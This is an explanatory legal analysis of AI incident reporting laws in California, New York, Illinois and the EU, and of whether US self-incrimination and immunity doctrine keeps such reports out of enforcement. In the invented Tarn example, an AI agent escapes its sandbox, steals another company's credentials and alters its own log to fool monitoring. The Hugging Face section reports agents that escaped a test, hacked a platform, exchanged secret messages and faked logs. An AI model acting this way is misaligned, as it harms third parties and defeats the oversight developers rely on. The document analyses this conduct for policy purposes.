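# Can mandatory AI incident reports be shielded from use in enforcement?

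## What AI developers must report and who may use the report

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to notify a government when a model does something dangerous. California passed the first such US law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed a similar duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. US federal law has no equivalent and does not broadly require AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has yet to cause concrete harm, though bills in Congress would change that (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

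The American state laws require frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to file an incident report when a critical safety incident occurs. The laws define this term more narrowly than its name suggests. The report goes to a receiving agency, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. The facts that help officials understand a danger can also help them with enforcement (fines, injunctions, licence decisions or prosecution) and help an injured party in a private lawsuit.

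Governments depend on these reports because they have few other ways to learn about the incidents they cover. Most of these incidents happen on a developer's own machines, often with models that nobody outside the company has used. Few companies volunteer the information. Only three of 13 companies in a recent study by a Stanford University group regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation.

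A company that expects its report to be used as evidence in court has reason to file late, describe the event in general terms, or decide that the event does not qualify. The state laws leave room for all three. The developer makes the first judgement on whether an incident meets the definition, and the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred. The report need only contain a date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

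The penalty for failing to report is also modest. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. "Large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them. A company's lawyers will compare these penalties with what a candid report might cost in other proceedings, and the report will sometimes cost more.

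Forbidding all use of the report could protect a company that ignored a clear warning and harmed people as a result. The company could put the worst facts in its report, then argue that nobody may use those facts against it. Victims would lose evidence they could not have found themselves, and other developers would learn that they can escape the consequences of a reckless act by reporting it. The extent of these problems depends on how the protection is drafted.

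### An invented incident

Tarn is an invented frontier developer. It is testing an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no route to the internet. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and escapes. It then enters the servers of Colby, another invented company, and copies the passwords and access keys that Colby's staff use. It also alters its own activity log, so Tarn's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

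Three months earlier, a Tarn engineer had emailed the head of security about the same flaw and asked for a fix, but nobody made one. Tarn discovers the intrusion on a Monday. On Wednesday, within 72 hours, the head of security writes, signs and sends an incident report. The report gives the date, identifies the flaw and mentions the engineer's email. Nobody has died or been physically harmed, but Colby has lost some weeks of work and some customers.

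The employee who signs the report also received the warning, so both the company and that employee face legal risk, and the law treats them differently. The email existed before the report, and an investigator could in principle find it without using the report. Colby has its own claim and, because it owns the servers, some of its own evidence.

Tarn may not have had to report at all. The Illinois Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if death or bodily injury results. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Tarn's case meets none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives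 its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The altered log might qualify. Because a cautious lawyer would advise Tarn to report and a bolder one would advise against it, fear of how the report might later be used could decide the matter. This example assumes that Tarn reported.

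### Where the report travels

Who receives the report first depends on the state. In California, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters and homeland security. In New York, it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, Tarn must send it at the same time to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, the state's chief civil enforcement lawyer.

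| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
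| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No | No; Article 78 requires confidentiality |
| Use bar | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section | None | None |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then notify whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. The statutes expressly include law enforcement agencies, so the police may be the first to receive a report of the most serious incidents.

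Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, allows the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section does not require them to consider whether sharing a report would expose the developer to fines or prosecution.

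New York's rule allows a wider range of recipients and is firmer about one of them. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* gives the office discretion to send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a county prosecutor or another state. The office must also consider sending them to the attorney general, "as appropriate". It need not send every report, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, is the only recipient named.

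Illinois skips the step. The attorney general has Tarn's report on the Wednesday, reviews it alongside the emergency management agency, and may pass it to the federal government or other state agencies. The same attorney general has the exclusive power to sue for the Act's civil penalties. (The emergency management agency can fine on its own account, at $1,000 a day, but only over a separate disclosure statement that large developers must file about their ownership and contacts.)

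An attorney general could use the report as evidence that a developer broke its own safety commitments. The Act requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. From 2028, the Illinois version must cover risks from a model that gets round oversight during internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that fails to report. California already penalizes such breaches, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters. If Tarn promised in its framework to fix known sandbox flaws promptly, the report it was legally required to file comes close to proving a breach, because it mentions the engineer's email.

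Section 30 of the Illinois Act provides that its duties are cumulative with duties under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An attorney general could therefore bring a consumer-protection case on the same facts. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems. They add that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and cyber statutes and argue that a developer "recklessly or knowingly" allowed its system's misconduct. The email to the head of security would be the most valuable document for a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness, and the prosecutor could use Tarn's report to find it.

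Colby, the company that Tarn's agent broke into, has the weakest access to the report. It cannot get the report through a public-records request, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. It also cannot sue under the Illinois Act, which creates no private right of action. But Colby can sue Tarn under ordinary law, for example for negligence, and then request Tarn's copy of the report in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The public-records exemption covers what an agency must give to members of the public who ask, so it does not by itself stop a court from ordering Tarn to produce its own copy.

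### Rules about readers and rules about use

The clauses described so far are confidentiality rules, which limit who may see a report. A use bar forbids governments or courts to use a report against whoever filed it. The difference matters when a report lawfully reaches someone with the power to punish. The attorney general of Illinois is an authorised reader of Tarn's report, and a confidentiality rule does not stop an authorised reader from acting on what the report contains. A use bar would restrict how the attorney general could use it. Congress wrote a use bar into its 2022 law on reports of cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, so American legislators are familiar with the device.

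Sections 1 to 35 of the Illinois Act, which contain its duties and penalties, do not bar the use of reports in enforcement. They include a public-records exemption, an instruction to weigh trade secrets and security before transmitting reports, and a rule that officials must limit access to reports "related to internal use" of models to staff with a specific need to know. That last rule may well apply to Tarn, since it was testing its agent internally. The rule would keep the report off a shared drive, but a lawyer in the attorney general's office who is preparing a case could still see it, because that lawyer has a specific need to know. California's section 22757.13 and New York's section 1422 follow the same pattern and do not bar use in enforcement either.

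California also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. As with incident reports, section 22757.13 exempts these summaries from public-records requests but does not bar anyone in government from relying on them. If Tarn's last summary had described its sandbox as secure, an attorney general could compare it with the incident report.

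The drafters probably omitted a use bar because they were worried about other threats to developers. The clauses on trade secrets and cybersecurity protect developers from competitors and attackers, and the public-records exemption protects them from embarrassment, whereas a use bar would protect them from the state. The Illinois text has one provision that softens enforcement, an exception for statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers honest mistakes in what a developer said, but not the conduct that an accurate report describes, so it doesn't help Tarn, whose report is accurate.

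### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act reaches the same result in a different way. It has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models, and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not specify a number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

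Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They generally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 will therefore produce few reports before then. The Omnibus did not postpone Article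 55.

Article 55 is the relevant article for Tarn, but whether it covers this incident is debatable. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials don't clearly meet this definition unless Colby's losses are large or personal data leaked. The Act also excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it reaches the market, so Tarn could argue that it is exempt if its agent ran on an unreleased model.

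If Tarn does report, the information falls under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, as Article 55 requires. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 78 also protects the effective conduct of inspections, investigations, and criminal and administrative proceedings, so confidentiality partly serves the enforcer by keeping investigations from leaking. Authorities may still exchange information with one another, and any obligation to provide information under national criminal law still applies. Nothing in Articles 55, 73 or 78 forbids an authority from relying on a report when it considers a fine.

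The European fines are much larger than the American ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Article 101 to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities fine other operators under Article 99, and the factors they must weigh include how they learned of the infringement, in particular whether the operator notified them. The drafters evidently expected that a company's own notification might lead to a fine, and they allowed for a smaller fine in return. This gives companies an incentive to report, but a weaker one than a use bar, because they must first accept that their report can start the case.

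### The Hugging Face breach

Something close to Tarn's case happened in the summer of 2026, and the reporting laws had almost no part in it. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the company counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had left the test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face.

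California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in his office's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it days later. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the attack.

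SB 53 had been in force for more than six months but did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law's definitions support the office on the main point, since nobody was hurt.

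Whether the incident fits the deception category is less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. But METR published this in late August, after Snow had spoken, and the category also requires a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase that officials and a company could dispute at length.

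The other American disclosure duties did not clearly apply either. Public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, but OpenAI was not yet publicly listed. State data-breach laws apply when certain personal information leaks, and when OpenAI disclosed the incident it was still unclear whether Hugging Face's customers had lost any data. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and Illinois's definition, which also requires death or injury, would probably have led to the same result as California's. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office that receives the reports does not have to publish even anonymised figures until 2027, so outsiders cannot check whether developers are complying.

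The public therefore knows only what the victim disclosed, what OpenAI chose to publish, and what investigators reported after OpenAI gave them access with conditions. METR and its partner Redwood Research examined 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Under the agreement, their report also does not cover what the company knew and when, which is the question that matters most for liability.

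After OpenAI came forward, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta also disclosed an incident. By 30 September, the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covered incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Reuters also linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

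In August a coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, the same month. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. California sued on 16 November.

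The suit rests on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that harms the community. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, an injunction and the return of money that people and organisations lost, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Because these are general laws, a rule that barred the use of incident reports only in seeking penalties under SB 53 would not have affected the case.

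The complaint also shows how an enforcer can use a developer's own account against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as proof of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's admission to his office, which has the power to sue, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No public source had given that number.

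In the same document, Bonta makes the opposite complaint, accusing OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations, and said that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. Nobody outside the company can say whether fear of litigation shaped what it withheld. But Bonta describes a company that shared what was already public and little else, which is what one would expect if its lawyers assumed that each new fact would appear in a legal complaint.

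OpenAI nonetheless urged California in August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. If California also required developers to report such break-ins, another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would be reported to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The current section 22757.13 would let that office forward the report to the attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI.

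## The American right against self-incrimination, and why companies do not have it

The first protection to consider against American prosecutors using Tarn's incident report is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to force anyone to be "a witness against himself" in a criminal case. This privilege against self-incrimination lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. It may protect some of the people who work at Tarn, but it does not protect the company, because the Supreme Court has refused since 1906 to extend it to companies.

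### The conditions of the privilege

Justice Lewis Powell wrote in the Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that a witness may claim the privilege in any proceeding, civil or criminal, including an agency's investigation. It covers any disclosure that the witness reasonably believes prosecutors could use as evidence or to find other evidence. Tarn's head of security could refuse to answer questions from an official of the Illinois emergency management agency, just as a witness in court could. The privilege applies only if a human being claims it, the government is compelling that person, what it compels is testimony, and the testimony carries a real danger of criminal conviction.

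The privilege requires a danger of criminal prosecution, which excludes most of what worries Tarn's lawyers. It does not protect against civil liability, public disgrace or the loss of a job, according to a Supreme Court ruling quoted in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. So it does not apply to Colby's negligence lawsuit, or to civil penalties under the Illinois Act unless a court finds them so punitive that they are really criminal, the question in the Supreme Court's Ward case of 1980. The danger becomes criminal when a prosecutor could bring fraud or computer-crime charges. Tarn's head of security, who received a warning three months before the break-in, has the most reason of anyone at the company to fear such charges.

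Compulsion matters most for documents. In 1886 the Supreme Court treated a person's private business papers as protected, but it later gave up that view. Justice Anthony Kennedy summarised the modern position in *Braswell v. United States* (1988): unless the government in some way compelled a person to prepare a business document, the Fifth Amendment does not prevent prosecutors from using its contents. A jury may therefore read the engineer's email to the head of security about the sandbox flaw, because nobody forced the engineer to write it.

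Testimony means disclosing what is in a person's mind, usually in speech or writing, although Kennedy noted that a physical act also counts if it reveals memory, perception or state of mind. An incident report therefore differs from nearly every other company document, because a law requires someone to write it and to set out what they know. If that duty fell on the head of security personally, they would have a serious claim to silence, subject to the cases on reporting duties (mainly Shapiro, Marchetti and Byers). But the Illinois Act puts the duty on the developer, which is a company.

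### The collective-entity rule

Under the collective-entity rule, companies and other organisations cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The rule began with *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which a corporate officer was subpoenaed for his company's papers. Hale already had immunity himself, so he claimed the privilege on the company's behalf. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that a corporation is "a creature of the State". Because the state grants a corporation its powers, it may inspect the books to see how the corporation has used them.

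Company officers then tried claiming the privilege for themselves. The president of one company refused to surrender its copybooks because they would incriminate him personally. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911) the Supreme Court held that an officer cannot withhold a company's documents just because he wrote or signed them, even when he is under indictment. The president had accepted the company's duty to produce the books when he took charge of them. The same reasoning would oblige Tarn's head of security to hand over the engineer's email and Tarn's copy of the incident report, even though the head of security signed the report.

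The argument about creatures of the state does not cover organisations that the state did not create, so the Court found other grounds for them, as Chief Justice William Rehnquist recounted in *Braswell*. In *United States v. White* (1944), an assistant supervisor of a labour union refused to give the union's records to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. The Court asked whether an organisation is so impersonal that it represents only its members' common interests, not anyone's private ones, and decided that a union is. It also reasoned that most evidence of an organisation's wrongdoing is in its own records, so many laws would be unenforceable if its officers could withhold them.

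Thirty years later, in *Bellis v. United States* (1974), the Court applied the rule to a law firm that had only three partners and had already dissolved. The test from *White*, which asked whether an organisation was impersonal, was hard to apply to such a small firm, and the justices conceded that it was often not much help. They relied instead on the fact that a partner holds the firm's papers as its representative. After *Bellis*, small size alone did not exempt an organisation from the rule.

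The practical reason applies most directly to frontier AI. Colby can prove from its own servers that something broke in and copied passwords, but the evidence that Tarn had known about the flaw for three months is in Tarn's email system. If a developer had a right to withhold its records, it could keep investigators from learning whether an accident was avoidable.

### Handing over a document as testimony

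In the 1970s defendants began to rely on another argument, that even if a document's contents may have no protection, the act of handing it over can communicate something. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976) the Supreme Court accepted that people who comply with a subpoena tacitly admit that the papers exist, that they have them, and that these are the papers the government asked for. Those admissions are sometimes testimony, but they were not in *Fisher*. The papers there were the work of a taxpayer's accountants, and the government already knew that they existed and where they were, so it learned almost nothing from getting them. In *United States v. Doe* (1984) the owner of an unincorporated business won on the same argument, because the lower courts had found that handing over the papers would tell the government something useful.

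In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), prosecutors demanded eleven broad categories of papers from Webster Hubbell, a former senior official of the Justice Department, who delivered 13,120 pages under a grant of immunity. They then used the papers to charge him with tax and fraud offences. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that they could not do this, because Hubbell had used his own knowledge to find and sort the papers and the prosecutors could not show that they had another way to get them. Answering a vague demand therefore takes more of a person's own knowledge than answering a precise one. An individual could make Hubbell's argument if a prosecutor asked for everything they had about sandbox flaws, but the argument would be much weaker against a request for one email of a known date.

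Tarn's staff would get little protection from this doctrine because of the Supreme Court's decision in Randy Braswell's case. Braswell bought and sold equipment, land and timber as a sole proprietor from 1965 to 1980, and then incorporated the business. His wife and mother sat on the board but had no authority over the business. In 1986 a grand jury ordered him to produce the records of his two companies, and he argued that the act of producing them would incriminate him. The Court acknowledged that he would have been entitled to try to prove this if he had never incorporated. But because he had, it held by five votes to four that he would be producing the records as the companies' agent, which made it the companies' act rather than his.

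The majority attached one limit to the ruling. If the person who handed over the records is put on trial, the government may tell the jury that the company produced them, but not that the defendant did. If the defendant held a prominent position at the company, the jury may still infer that the defendant had the records or knew what was in them.

Kennedy wrote for the four dissenters, including William Brennan and Antonin Scalia, who seldom agreed. He objected that treating Braswell as a mere agent was a fiction, because the government had addressed its subpoena to him by name, was investigating him, and wanted his own knowledge of which papers were which. Kennedy also thought the limit on what the jury may hear undercut the majority's reasoning, because if the act was not personal testimony, there was no reason to hide it. In his view, the government should have granted Braswell immunity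 for the act of production alone and then used the contents of the records against everyone, including him.

Kennedy has the better argument about the limit, which the majority never convincingly explains. Rehnquist's answer to the proposed immunity is stronger. Once the government grants immunity, prosecutors must prove that the rest of their evidence came from somewhere else, and they may lose evidence they obtained properly. Two years later, the North case showed how heavy that burden can be.

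The dissent would not have helped Tarn, because all nine justices agreed that a company has no privilege of its own. Some defence lawyers want to reopen that question, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers has published an article arguing that the basis for Hale is no longer valid and that lawyers should consider claiming the privilege "for the right client". Companies have won other constitutional rights since 1906, including the right to spend money on political speech, so the argument isn't frivolous. But a developer that relied on it to withhold an incident report would be risking a penalty on the chance that the Supreme Court overturns more than a century of its own decisions.

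### Who at Tarn could stay silent

The engineer who sent the warning can refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them. Their answers seem unlikely to do so, since they reported the flaw and asked for a fix. That also makes them a natural witness for the prosecution.

The head of security has a narrow claim to the right. They must hand over company records, as Wilson and Braswell did, but they need not explain them. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the contempt conviction of a union officer who would not say where the union's missing books were. The Court reasoned that whoever takes charge of an organisation's records accepts a duty to produce them, but does not agree to be convicted "out of his own mouth".

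An incident report belongs to the company and goes to the government in the company's name, like a company record, but someone has to write it from their own knowledge, like the answers that Curcio refused to give. Neither of these cases settles whether a state could force a particular employee to write it. Most likely, the head of security may decline and Tarn must find someone else, because a company without a privilege still has to comply. Companies that receive a subpoena commonly appoint a substitute in the same way. Rehnquist doubted that a substitute works when only the person under suspicion knows where things are, but at Tarn the engineer knows about the flaw and the logs of the intrusion are on the company's machines.

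In the example, the head of security did sign the report on the Wednesday, which greatly weakens their position. If prosecutors offered the report as evidence, the head of security would argue that a 72-hour legal deadline had compelled it. Prosecutors would answer that the law had compelled Tarn, and that no official had ordered the head of security to do anything. They could also offer the report as Tarn's own statement and leave out who signed it. A cautious lawyer would advise the head of security to get separate legal advice before signing, and would advise Tarn to choose another author.

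A founder who is the sole developer could rely on Doe if the business were unincorporated. After incorporating, the founder would be in Braswell's position, with one possible exception. In a footnote, the Braswell majority left open whether its rule applies when the custodian is the company's only employee and officer, since a jury would then inevitably conclude that the custodian had produced the records. Few people could pay alone for a training run of 10^26 operations, so this question is unlikely to come up soon under the frontier laws.

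### What the state must give for testimony

The government can compel testimony despite the privilege by granting immunity, which removes the danger of self-incrimination. Immunity has three grades. Use immunity bars prosecutors from using the compelled statement itself against the person who made it. Derivative-use immunity also bars them from using evidence they found by following up the statement. Transactional immunity bars them from prosecuting the person for the matter at all, whatever evidence they have.

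Use immunity alone cannot replace the privilege. The Supreme Court held this in *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), which concerned a federal statute that kept a witness's testimony out of court but let prosecutors use it to find other evidence. The Court also wrote that a valid statute must give "absolute immunity" from prosecution for the offence. Sixteen days later Senator Shelby Cullom introduced a bill to meet that standard. This kind of protection, called transactional immunity, became the usual form in federal law until 1970, when Congress replaced it with a ban on using the testimony or any evidence derived from it.

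The Supreme Court upheld the new immunity statute in Kastigar by five votes to two. Witnesses before a grand jury in California had refused to testify in 1971 despite an order granting them the new immunity, and a court had jailed them for contempt. Powell reasoned that the privilege had never protected anyone from prosecution, only from having to supply the evidence. If prosecutors cannot use a witness's testimony or any evidence derived from it, he wrote, the witness is in substantially the same position as one who stayed silent, and the Constitution requires no more. Prosecutors who later charge the witness must therefore prove that all their evidence has a legitimate source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

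Justice Thurgood Marshall did not believe the safeguard would work. He wrote that only the prosecutors know how they got their evidence, so a witness who suspects that they followed a lead from the testimony has little chance of proving it. He added that even an honest prosecutor cannot vouch for hundreds of investigators. Marshall thought that only transactional immunity was enough. Later cases showed that he was right about how hard it is to trace evidence, although in the most famous of them the prosecution failed because of that difficulty.

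Under the current statute, the U.S. Code's *Immunity generally*, a witness gets immunity only after refusing to testify on the basis of the privilege and then being told by the person presiding of an order to testify. The immunity does not cover perjury or false statements. The U.S. Code's *Court and grand jury proceedings* and the sections that follow it set out who may issue an order. A federal agency can issue one with the Attorney General's approval, but every order must concern an "individual". Filing an incident report involves neither a refusal nor an order, so the person who signs one gets no immunity under this statute.

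State agencies such as California's Office of Emergency Services would have to use their own states' immunity laws. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court held that when a state compels testimony under immunity, federal officials may not use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, to convict the witness. The rule does not bind foreign prosecutors. It also does not protect a company whose report one government forwards to another, because it rests on the witness's privilege against self-incrimination, which companies lack.

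Immunity can also arise without any order. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the state was investigating whether police officers had fixed traffic tickets. Officials told the officers that they could refuse to answer questions but would lose their jobs for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because forcing someone to choose between their job and self-incrimination is a form of compulsion. *Garrity* protects public employees because the government is their employer. If Tarn, a private company, threatened to dismiss its head of security for refusing to sign, the head of security would have to show that the state was behind the threat to rely on *Garrity*.

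### How immunity undid the North conviction

Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, helped run the secret arms sales to Iran whose profits went to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 Congress compelled him to testify under use and derivative-use immunity, and he did so for six days on live television. At the same time, Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel (a prosecutor appointed from outside the Justice Department), was preparing criminal charges.

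Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel warned Congress in April 1987 that immunity could destroy a later prosecution. It hurried to record the statements of likely witnesses before North testified, and its staff avoided his testimony. The trial judge excused every potential juror who remembered any of it and told witnesses to speak only from their own knowledge. In May 1989 the jury convicted North on three of twelve counts.

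The D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in July 1990, two to one. The judges accepted that Walsh's staff had avoided the testimony and found their witnesses independently, but many of the witnesses had not avoided it. Officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the White House had watched North testify, read transcripts and written summaries of what he said, partly to prepare colleagues for their own appearances. Robert McFarlane, the former national security adviser, had asked to testify to Congress a second time to respond to North, and had then remembered things he had not mentioned before. The majority ruled that when witnesses use immunised testimony to refresh their memories or organise their thoughts, the government is using it, even if all they say is true. The trial court would have to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

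At the new hearing McFarlane testified that North's account had "colored" his own, and Walsh agreed to dismiss the charges in September 1991, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*. In *U.S. v. Poindexter* (1992), the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions of North's superior, John Poindexter, because Walsh had not shown that Poindexter's compelled testimony had not been used at his trial. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who had dissented in North's case, complained on rehearing in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Oliver L. North* that her colleagues had in effect turned limited use immunity into transactional immunity.

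An incident report kept within one or two agencies would reach far fewer witnesses than North's highly public testimony did. Unless the report leaked, a prosecutor in Tarn's case would therefore start from a better position than Walsh did.

### The Blackwater incident reports

In another case the compelled statements were part of an incident report, and they did leak. On 16 September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a State Department security contractor, opened fire in Nisur Square in Baghdad, killing 14 Iraqi civilians and wounding 20. State Department investigators interviewed the 19 guards within hours. Two days later each guard signed a written statement, on a form promising that the government would not use the statement, or evidence derived from it, against the signer in a criminal proceeding. Newspapers soon quoted the department's incident report, and ABC News obtained all 19 written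 statements. Guards who later became the main grand jury witnesses had read the coverage.

The government conceded that the written statements counted as compelled under Garrity, even though the guards worked for a contractor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then spent three weeks hearing 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team, on how far the statements had spread. It found that the statements had tainted much of the evidence and dismissed the charges against all five defendants.

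In *United States v. Slough* (2011), the D.C. Circuit revived the case against four of the Blackwater guards. The government had dropped the charge against the fifth but could bring it again. The appeals court found that the trial judge had wrongly excluded witnesses' entire testimony when only parts of it could have come from the guards' statements. If a guard described something that appeared in none of the statements, the description could hardly have come from them. If Blackwater's representatives had also given the press a claim that appeared in the statements, the judge had to ask whether the witness would have given the evidence without the statements. Evidence tainted by one defendant's statement was not automatically inadmissible against the others. Juries eventually convicted four of the guards, whom President Trump pardoned in 2020.

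Under North and Slough, prosecutors face a heavy but manageable burden. They can still win if they recorded their witnesses' accounts early, or if they can separate what a witness saw from what the witness read. Neither decision settles whether prosecutors may read an immunised statement and use it to shape strategy, such as whom to charge or how to cross-examine. Appeals courts disagree about this, and the D.C. Circuit left it open in North because Walsh's staff had hardly seen the testimony.

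### Tarn's case under each grade of immunity

Suppose Tarn's head of security had refused to write anything on the Wednesday, and an official had then obtained an order compelling a written statement with the same facts, including the engineer's email. A prosecutor is considering charging the head of security with a computer crime that requires proof of recklessness. Under transactional immunity, the prosecutor could not bring the charge, however strong the evidence. Under the other grades of immunity, the prosecutor could still use the following evidence.

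| Evidence | Use immunity only | Use and derivative-use immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The compelled statement | Excluded | Excluded |
| The engineer's email, which investigators found through the statement | Admissible | Excluded |
| The same email, which the engineer gave to investigators unprompted | Admissible | Admissible if the prosecutor proves that source |
| The engineer's testimony, after reading the statement | Admissible | Admissible only where reading the statement did not shape it |
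| Colby's server records, which Colby supplied itself | Admissible | Admissible |

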